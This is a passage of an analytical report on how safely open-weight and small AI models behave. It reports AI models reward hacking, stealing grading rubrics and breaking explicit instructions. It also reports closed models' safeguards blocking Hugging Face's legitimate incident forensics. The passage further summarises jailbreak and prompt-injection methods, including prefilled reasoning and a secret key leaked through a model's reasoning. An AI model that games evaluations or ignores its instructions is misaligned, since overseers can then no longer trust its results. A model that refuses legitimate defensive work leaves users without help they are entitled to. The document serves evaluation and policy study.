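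A signature can't show that the developer's own version was safe. Researchers at the security company F5 Labs note that developers of open models usually don't disclose their training data. They also report that attackers have hidden ordinary malware in model files. The two backdoors, by contrast, were researchers' demonstrations, which show that such an attack is possible but not that it is common.

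On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding weaknesses in a model, training it to correct them and measuring the effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, has built NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks into a safety index that covers both open and closed models. The index tests responses to harmful and legitimate requests, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The index is closer to what buyers of small models need than another hard biology test, but someone who downloads a modified copy of a model would have to run the tests again.

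### What open weights offer

Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 attack is a good example of how open weights can help defenders. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first sent the material to closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

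Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, so the attackers' data and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have a capable model of their own ready before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

Closed models also carried out the attack. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that OpenAI had deliberately weakened the hacking safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model for the test they escaped from. The incident is therefore poor evidence that open weights are especially dangerous, though it is little guide to how criminals will use them.

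It is also weak evidence that small models are useful, because GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, according to Forkast, and a model small enough to run on a laptop might not have managed the same analysis. A closed-model company could solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams a version that refuses less, but some organisations would still be unwilling or unable to send the company their passwords and customer data.

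Researchers also benefit from open weights. Some work on how models reason requires direct access to their parameters, and outsiders can repeat a developer's tests only if they have the same model. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the safety gap because Meta and Alibaba had published their weights. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute credits open models with increasing transparency and allowing many more people to look for flaws, but warns that they carry risks of their own.

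The companies that signed July's open letter went further and argued that openness may be one of the most important routes to AI safety. In the letter, which Microsoft published, they warn that relying on a few closed providers creates single points of failure and leaves outsiders unable to detect some faults. Open models help many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software.

Whether defenders gain more than attackers probably depends on how quickly defenders can act, and they can respond faster to software flaws than to a biological virus. The balance also depends on the model's size. A clinic with unreliable internet access can use a small open model without sending patients' records elsewhere, and a university can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. The safety gap results suggest that publishing a small model adds much less weapons risk than publishing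 a large one.

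## Safety behaviour that capability scores do not predict

Two models with the same score on a chemistry exam have similar capability, but they can respond very differently when someone asks for help with a bomb.

Most tests of disposition cover refusals, prompt injection or reward hacking. Refusals matter when the user means harm. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and the model follows them when it reads the text. The victim is usually the user. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) contains tasks that give models chances to do this, for example by skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates their work.

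### Requests for help with terrorism

In 2026, Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works with technology companies against terrorist use of the internet, piloted a benchmark for requests of this kind. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models ranged in size from seven billion parameters to flagship scale. The questions came from 26 categories in a much longer list of ways to misuse AI for terrorism.

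The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous and then gave the full answer. A grader who checked only whether a response began with a refusal would have counted those as safe. Around a third of all responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

Refusals depended heavily on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Developers may have trained their models mainly on the questions they expected. Some of this compliance is defensible, because a journalist and a terrorist can need the same advice about avoiding surveillance.

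The models also complied more often when the user claimed to be a researcher (42% of requests) than when the user openly intended harm (17%), although the technical content was the same. The 42% isn't simply a failure rate, since some people who say they are researchers are telling the truth, but it is easy to lie about one's job and a model usually can't check.

Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, without following up or trying to get around refusals, so it regards its compliance figures as a lower bound on what a persistent user could get. The average refusal rate of 57% also includes two models whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Leaving those two out would raise the refusal rate to about 61%, assuming every model was asked the same number of questions.

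The organisation concluded that whether a model is open or closed "is not the fault line". Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese developer MiniMax close behind. Even the largest version of Falcon3 has only about 10 billion parameters, so a small open model can evidently refuse well. However, a weak model may also rank as safe partly because its answers are of little use.

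The pilot is too small to settle the comparison. It included only four closed models and averaged about 90 responses per model, which is too few to rank models that differ by several points. Tech Against Terrorism designed the benchmark, graded the answers and reported the results, and it argues for more testing by specialists like itself.

### Why testers disagree about GLM-5.2

GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's evaluation, which suggests a much sharper difference between open and closed models. The Next Web quotes SaferAI's Henry Papadatos: "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk".

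CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most of 30 questions about offensive hacking, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 messages for each. None of these tasks was framed as openly malicious, and GLM-5.2 never refused. SaferAI's tasks were probably closer to these than to the 30 questions, which would explain most of the apparent disagreement. A criminal could get round such a model's refusals by leaving out the reason for the request.

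GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI graded how fully the models answered but not whether the answers were correct. A detailed but wrong procedure could therefore make a model look as dangerous as a correct one would.

Testers got similarly mixed results with GLM-5.3. According to Help Net Security, it refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios. But Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* that, in Anthropic's tests, the released version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models. This finding is more credible because it favours a competitor.

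Anthropic also found that the refusals were easy to get around. A deceptive prompt that cast GLM-5.3 as an autonomous attacker worked 64% of the time. Supplying the beginning of the model's reasoning worked 92% of the time. Anyone who runs their own copy of the model can use the second method without changing its weights.

A refusal rate means little unless the tester reports how they worded the requests, whether the requests were single questions or long tasks, and how hard they tried to get past refusals.

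CAISI tested safeguards on American models with the companies' filters switched on, and on open models without any added filters. This is a fair comparison of what users would encounter, but it doesn't separate the models' own dispositions from the effect of outside safeguards. Closed models' safeguards can also fail. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

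### Standard tests and persistent attackers

Some open models score about as well as a leading closed model on standard safety tests. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared the three open models with Claude Opus 4.8. It combined published benchmarks on refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks, resisting prompt injection, protecting secrets and staying faithful to a source document. Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored within two points of Claude.

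The researchers then had an AI agent attack each model. The agent, which ran on GLM-5.2, invented an attack, tried it, and changed its approach if the attack failed. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it worked on a second run and passed a review meant to find reasons to reject it.

| Model | Score on standard tests | Attack ideas that worked | Score under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
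| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 95 | 6 of 60 | 90 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 94 | 27 of 64 | 58 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 94 | 31 of 63 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 79 | 40 of 63 | 35 |

Many of the failures were in the models' written reasoning, which the standard tests don't grade. In one case, DeepSeek's instructions included a secret key and a rule against revealing it in the final answer. An attacker posing as an engineer asked DeepSeek to compare the key with a new one and reply only with a status message. DeepSeek's reply was harmless, but its reasoning repeated the key in full. The leak matters only if an attacker can read the reasoning, which some services show to users or save in logs.

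The size of the gap is uncertain. The agent tried only about 12 ideas for each model in each area, chose different ideas for different models, and might choose others in a rerun. The study's figures don't quite support its claim that the open models lost far more ground than Claude "across every dimension". DeepSeek's prompt-injection score barely changed, and Kimi's score for staying faithful to a source fell by about four points, the same as Claude's. Still, attacks worked 10% of the time on Claude and between 42% and 63% of the time on the open models, a large difference even for a small study.

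Several parties involved in the study had an interest in the result. Superagent, an AI safety vendor, wrote the study, and the cloud provider Ubicloud commissioned and published it. In the study, Superagent recommends an extra layer of safety software. It also acknowledges that Claude Opus 4.8, the model that performed best, helped run the tests and write the report.

Superagent thinks the gap comes mostly from the safety software around Claude, though it didn't test this. If so, a company that hosts an open model could add similar protection, such as Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. Added filters should help more with prompt injection than with misuse. A company wants to protect itself from hidden instructions, but someone who wants harmful help can leave the filter off.

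The results also show that a score on one exam is a poor guide to safety behaviour. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4%, yet they had the highest and lowest scores under adaptive attack. However, Opus 4.8 was well ahead on a software benchmark, so a broader measure of ability might have predicted the order of these two models.

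### Hidden instructions and cheating

The widest differences come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports most of the results below, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A lower rate is better on both tests.

| Test | Model | Weights | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
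| Reward hacking | GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | 0.8% |
| Reward hacking | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 4.1% |
| Reward hacking | Grok 4.7 | Closed | 50.9% |
| Reward hacking | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | 62.8% |
| Prompt injection | Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% |
| Prompt injection | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% |

The reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but not for the difference between either of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

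For prompt injection, Gray Swan counts whether any of up to 15 attacks succeeds. If each attack has the same independent chance of success, $q$, and $r$ is the reported rate, then

$$q = 1 - (1 - r)^{1/15}$$

This gives an attack success rate of about 17% for Nemotron, 7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 0.16% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures are rough because real attacks vary in quality. But even at 0.16%, an attacker who got the model to read 1,000 hostile messages would have about a 79% chance of succeeding at least once. An agent that reads every email a company receives could eventually see that many. A cheap model may face more attacks because people can afford to have it read more.

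Gray Swan funds its own public evaluations and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. It also does private work for AI companies, and its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The results don't show obvious favouritism towards its partners. For example, Gray Swan developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

Closed frontier models have much higher reward-hacking rates on other tests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) collects several examples. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark, sometimes by trying to steal the grading rubric. The coding company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63%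 of the successful solutions as finding a known answer rather than working one out.

These models are older than those in Gray Swan's table, and Anthropic may have reduced the problem since. But the tests also give models different opportunities to cheat, so a low rate on Gray Swan's 25 scenarios doesn't show that a model rarely cheats elsewhere.

Reward hacking can also make capability scores wrong. If Cursor's figure is right, much of the measured success came from finding answers, and a model that followed the rules more strictly would have scored lower. Irregular saw similar behaviour in GLM-5.3. Help Net Security reports that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had explicitly forbidden it, and used that code to reach correct answers. Irregular warns that rewarding such answers during training could make a model more likely to break instructions.

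### Size, price, openness and effort

None of these tests can isolate what makes a model behave well. Openness is the most obvious explanation for weakness to prompt injection, since the two worst results in the table belong to open models, but GLM-5.2 is also open and resisted all 31 public prompt injection attacks that CAISI tried on it. When CAISI's software searched for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones.

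Openness explains less about which models reward hack. Open models from Nvidia, Z.AI and Moonshot were among the worst, but so were the closed Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a Reuters count of at least 20 studies documenting deception, concealed failures and attempts to get around restrictions by agents running on Chinese models. This count can't show that Chinese or open models misbehave more often, because it doesn't include how many studies looked for the same behaviour in other models.

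Low price doesn't reliably predict unsafe behaviour either. Gemini 3.8 Flash is cheap and had a very high reward-hacking rate. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also cost less than their developers' top models, and Gray Swan lists them among five models with the lowest rates, all between 0.7% and 9.5%.

The developer seems to matter more. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates of reward hacking, which suggests that these companies' training methods help, although those models are also closed and highly capable, which could also explain the result. One company can do very well on one behaviour and badly on another. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting prompt injection, while its Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the highest rates of reward hacking. Google may have worked harder on prompt injection, or it may have given Argon, its more expensive model, more safety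 training. Comparing both models on both tests would help to distinguish these explanations.

There is very little evidence about truly low-end models, because most of the models in these tests are too capable to count as low-end. Tech Against Terrorism tested some small models, but its headline figures combine all sizes. In the earlier Llama results, larger models refused dangerous biology questions more reliably, which suggests that small models may be easier to persuade to give harmful answers. However, Falcon3's high rank suggests that this is not necessarily true of every small model.

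A better experiment would attack several sizes of model from one developer, all trained in the same way, without external filters. Repeating the attacks on the same weights with filters added would show how much the filters contribute. Outside researchers can do this with open models because they can control everything that surrounds the model.

### What developers already test

Frontier developers do test how their models tend to behave. Refusal tests are routine, and the model card for Gemini 3.8 Flash includes a measure of unsafe answers. Gray Swan evaluates models privately for the leading laboratories. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then looked for the answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment to its Frontier Safety Framework.

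These companies therefore look at more than what their models can do, but capability tests and tests of disposition usually lead to different decisions. A high biology score can trigger extra safeguards under a company's policy, while there is often no such threshold for reward hacking.

Pre-release testing also has gaps. Tech Against Terrorism points out that CAISI's testing agreements cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Help with choosing a target or evading the police falls outside these areas, and the models in the pilot complied most often with requests about operational security and planning.

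The larger gap is among developers of open models. CAISI found that Z.AI had reported no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or agent security, and The Next Web reports that Z.AI published no safety framework for the model. The tests already existed and outsiders ran them, but GLM-5.2 had been available for download for about three weeks by the date of CAISI's report. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3, by contrast, included two weeks of safety testing.

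## Harms that need little capability

Fraud, voice cloning, fake sexual images and mass disinformation use text, sound or pictures that a computer can produce without a laboratory or a skilled operator. In 2019, an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. According to Puri, it ran on a variant of pix2pix, an image model light enough for ordinary hardware, and people downloaded it more than 95,000 times in its first week. People kept using copies after the original code repository shut down. Frontier benchmarks would have missed the risk from DeepNude because they test skills an image model lacks, such as answering virology questions or breaking into networks.

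### What it takes to run a campaign

Puri, a researcher at RAND, argues that safety policy neglects models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. To find out how quickly small models are improving, he collected more than 5,000 open models' average scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics, science and following instructions from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. For each date, he took the models that had beaten a given score and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months.

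The data are older than the paper, which is dated January 2026. It lists May 2025 access dates for several sources, and the newest Llama models in its comparison are version 3.3. The highest score on the leaderboard was only 52%. Puri accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. His measure, typical model size, would also fall if hobbyists uploaded many variants of one good small model, even if nobody had made a better one.

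Puri then estimated the computing power that someone would need to repeat four real campaigns with small open models.

| Campaign | What the attacker generates | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud against the company Ubiquiti, 2015 | About 10,000 emails to 1,000 employees | Two weeks |
| Network of automated accounts posting about Brexit | About 65,000 posts | Two weeks |
| Fake nudes on the scale of DeepNude | About 100,000 images | About a month |
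| Phone fraud with a cloned voice | A spoken reply each time the victim speaks | One or two seconds |

Puri measured how much work each kind of output took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and varied the size of the model, the length of the messages and the time allowed. He also raised the upper estimates tenfold to cover tasks he had left out, such as researching victims. Even at those estimates, ten V100s would have had more than enough capacity for every campaign, and Puri writes that a buyer could get them on eBay for thousands of dollars.

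For text, an attacker may need even less. The largest Brexit-style campaign in the simulation has 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in total. At the $0.11 per million tokens that AISLE reported for gpt-oss-20b, they would cost about $1.10.

The simulation shows that attackers could afford to generate the material, but it doesn't show that the campaigns would work. Puri acknowledges nobody has fully proven that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough to run them. He also assumes that the email fraudster already controls the necessary company accounts, though gaining that control may be the hardest part of the crime.

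Some of the studies he cites suggest that small models can at least make convincing fakes. People identified fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, slightly better than chance. In another study, listeners detected about 60% of synthetic recordings from a collection that included output from a model with under 10 million parameters.

### Why a lower compute threshold wouldn't help

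Puri argues that if governments tried to catch these campaigns by lowering the amount of computing that triggers a rule, they would also catch ordinary work. He compared the campaigns with five legitimate uses and concluded that all five needed more computing than any of the campaigns.

That conclusion seems too strong for the smallest uses. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so 65,000 posts of 75 tokens from a model with seven billion parameters would take about $7 \times 10^{16}$ operations. Puri's estimates for the legitimate uses are:

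| Legitimate use | Operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ |
| Checking a 1,000-person company's email for phishing | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ |
| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | $10^{16}$ to $10^{17}$ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ |
| Training a recommendation system once | $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ |

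On these figures, a rule strict enough to catch the posts would also catch the protein research and the recommendation system, but not the call centre. An operation count can't show whether a chip is producing propaganda or predicting proteins, so Puri's objection holds for at least some common scientific and commercial work.

### Persuasion and model size

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested whether larger models write more persuasive messages. They had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American policy issues, then ran an experiment with 25,982 American adults. Each participant read either one message from a model, one from a human researcher, or, in the control group, none.

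A message from a model of average size, about 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points towards the message's position. Larger models were more persuasive, but the gains shrank quickly with size. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, frontier models at the time, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters. The small models roughly matched messages written by people, and no model significantly beat them. Puri therefore overstates the finding when citing the study as evidence that models this small were more persuasive than people.

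The researchers also looked for features that might explain why larger models were more persuasive. The only reliable predictor was whether a model wrote clearly, stayed on the subject and argued for the side it was given. Models that scored two or less out of three on this measure were not persuasive at all, while the frontier models all scored three. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that writing a single persuasive political message requires only modest ability. An earlier version of the study, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024), reports that training on 10,000 freely available examples made a basic model as persuasive as Meta's own seven-billion-parameter chat model.

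Size mattered more in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models discussed political issues with 76,977 British adults. Ten times as much training compute added about 1.6 percentage points to a model's persuasive effect. Further training for persuasion raised Llama 3.1 8B's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the overall trend, a 3-point gain from compute alone would take nearly 80 times as much compute.

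That result came from a system in which the 8B model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and a version of GPT-4o chose the one most likely to persuade. The whole system was therefore much larger than a model that runs on a laptop. Someone without access to a strong closed model would have to train an open one to choose the replies, which might work less well.

Instructing models to use facts and evidence also made them 27% more persuasive than a basic prompt did. But the methods that increased persuasion made the models' claims less accurate. A test that rewards accuracy could therefore give a more persuasive model a lower score.

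The best models can now persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), frontier models changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did. They were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The advantage seems to come from how much information the models supplied. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. A model limited to human length and speed only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

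A small model can also write long replies quickly, but the researchers tested only frontier models, so nobody knows whether it would have the same advantage. The results suggest that a better model could still help propagandists and fraudsters in a long conversation, so frontier models may not be more capable than these users need. A small model is probably adequate for a single message.

### Cases that name the model

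Puri observes that reports of AI-enabled crime rarely disclose which model the offenders used. Victims usually see only the message or image.

One of the clearest recent cases is CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs fake news websites. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future found evidence that the network was running its own uncensored models, based on Meta's Llama 3, instead of relying on Western AI services. This is evidence that some people who misuse AI choose an open model even when more capable closed ones exist, as the disruption analogy predicts. It isn't clear evidence about low-end models, because Llama 3 models range from small ones to one with 405 billion parameters.

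CopyCop also shows that AI-generated text may achieve little by itself. In 2024, the network registered 120 websites in three days and used more than 1,000 fake author profiles. But by early June, its new AI-generated content had received almost no amplification on social media, according to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders*. In 2025, Recorded Future reported that the network's material regularly attracted high engagement, with help from pro-Russian influencers and self-described journalists. Those promoters may have contributed more to the change than the new models did.

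Operation Overload, another pro-Russian campaign, is harder to classify. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts nearly 600 pieces of falsified content since September 2024. Researchers told WIRED, in *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, that the campaign appeared to use image and voice generators available to anyone. The only one they could identify with any confidence was the image generator Flux AI. Flux comes in open and closed versions, so it's unclear whether the campaign used an open-weight model.

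Fraud statistics are even less informative about models. Puri cites FBI figures of $2.9 billion in losses from business email scams in 2023, but that total includes scams carried out without AI. In a survey by the security company McAfee, a quarter of American adults had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. The share who were victims themselves must be smaller, and many people can't tell whether a voice was synthetic. These figures show that the crimes are common, but they don't measure how much AI adds to them, let alone how much small models do.

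Sexual images made without consent can cause harm as soon as they exist. Puri links cloned versions of DeepNude to sextortion, in which offenders threaten to publish such images unless the victim pays. Making child sexual abuse material is a serious crime in many countries, which also restricts how evaluators can test for it. An image generator that produces realistic people already has much of the necessary ability, so testing its skill would reveal little about this risk. The developer's choice of training data and the strength of the safeguards matter more.

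### Left out on purpose

Frontier benchmarks mostly leave these harms out by design, because companies set most of their thresholds for weapons and hacking. Persuasion is a partial exception. According to the 2024 version of the persuasion study, leading laboratories were developing ways to evaluate and forecast how persuasive their models would become.

Companies usually deal with fraud and sexual images through usage rules, filters and account bans rather than capability tests. This is reasonable for a closed model, because capability tests cover the harms that would be disastrous even once, and monitoring catches offenders as they appear. Companies lose most of this monitoring when they release a model's weights.

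Refusal training is only a partial substitute. Puri points out that the script for a phone scam may closely resemble one for legitimate telemarketing. Refusing every such request would make a model useless to honest sales staff, but accepting them all would help fraudsters.

Capability tests for these harms can also have a ceiling effect. If nearly every model can write a convincing scam email, nearly every model will pass, and the test won't help a developer decide which ones to release. This is a good reason to leave basic scam writing out of a capability benchmark, although evaluators could still measure whether a model makes long frauds cheaper to run.

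### Frequent harm and rare catastrophe

Developers whose policies concentrate on severe harm have a strong case for doing so. A single engineered pandemic could kill more people than decades of fraud, and society can't learn from repeated attempts if the first is catastrophic. Banks, police and online platforms already deal with fraud and can adjust their defences as it changes. Few specialists can test a model's biological abilities, so it makes sense for them to work on the danger that other institutions are least able to handle.

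Puri replies that threats from small models are becoming more severe, more frequent and harder to detect. Critics who share this view can add that there are already many victims, while estimates of catastrophic risk depend heavily on judgement. A policy that waits for a model to approach a catastrophic threshold may do nothing for those victims.

The answer depends on how often a harm happens, how bad it is and how much a particular model adds to the risk. The comparison below uses the FBI's figure of $2.9 billion for yearly losses from email fraud and assumes that a pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The figures for the models' effects are invented.

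| Model | Increase in fraud | Added fraud losses per year | Added yearly chance of a pandemic | Expected pandemic losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 5% | $145 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| Weak open model | 3% | $87 million | 1 in 100 million | $100,000 |

Most of the expected harm from the strong model comes from the pandemic, while almost all of the expected harm from the weak one comes from fraud. Someone could therefore agree with the developers about frontier models and with their critics about low-end models. Dollar losses also leave out much of what matters, including deaths and what someone goes through when classmates share a fake nude of them.

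The fraud figures can be much smaller when they count only the fraud a new model adds. People already have Llama 3, so another weak text model may help fraudsters very little. If it increased fraud by only 0.1%, or $2.9 million a year, fraud would still be the larger concern unless the model's added chance of causing a pandemic exceeded about 1 in 3.4 million. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so people with different views about biological risk could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

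The case for holding back new models is also weaker if they add little harm. If most of the harm comes from models people already have, better fraud checks at banks and faster removal of fake images would probably prevent more of it than another pre-release test. A new model deserves closer attention when it makes something cheap for the first time, such as an hour-long live voice call by a computer.

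### Tests that start from the actor

CSIS recommends that evaluators use the ladder and gate described earlier to measure the distance to harm for a particular person or group. The height of the gate represents how hard the outcome is to reach, not how bad it would be, so even a terrible harm can have a low gate.

The article lists what an evaluation should specify. It applies the approach to hacking, biology, and nuclear and military systems, and mentions propaganda only briefly. CopyCop shows how the same list could work for disinformation:

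| What to specify | For a network like CopyCop |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome | Many people believe a false story |
| What the actor already has | Websites, fake journalists and friendly influencers |
| The obstacle the model removes | The cost of writing thousands of articles |
| What changes | Greater scale, and less exposure to monitoring by AI companies |
| What still stands in the way | Getting people to read and trust the articles |
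| Possible help for defenders | Faster detection of copied or coordinated articles |

A new network without influencers might achieve almost nothing with the same model, but a benchmark that graded only the articles would score both networks the same.

Zhang's more detailed taxonomy describes the actor by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the relevant field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five levels. One example is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone for several months with a university laboratory and less than $1,000. Another is a group of five criminals with moderate funds who want to make money within a week. The two profiles call for different tests because the graduate may need help with planning, while the criminals may need information about their targets.

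Existing policies are much less precise. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' policies and found that some used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia didn't describe who might use their models for weapons or hacking. Magic, a coding company, was unusually specific. It imagined a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Large developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, mostly haven't published such descriptions.

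A clear profile of the attacker helps evaluators make practical choices, such as how many attempts to give a model. It can also show that a frontier-style test is designed for an attacker with more resources. Ten second-hand V100s, for example, would put Puri's attacker in Zhang's second-lowest budget category, $1,000 to $50,000. To represent that person, an evaluator could test a small model whose refusals someone else has already removed, without assuming a team that can retrain a large one.

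The levels still leave room for disagreement. Zhang assigns the graduate a level of AI skill that normally means running one's own models, but describes the graduate as having little experience beyond consumer chatbots. His taxonomy also covers only weapons and hacking, because the literature on frontier risk emphasises them. Tests designed around actors will therefore cover fraud only if evaluators choose to include a fraudster.

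Evaluators would also need a way to measure success without defrauding anyone. Building on the Save the Children experiment, they could ask consenting participants to talk to a small open model, a frontier model or a person, and compare how much each group gives to a real charity. The result would be closer to the harm than another exam score, though giving to a charity isn't the same as falling for a scam.
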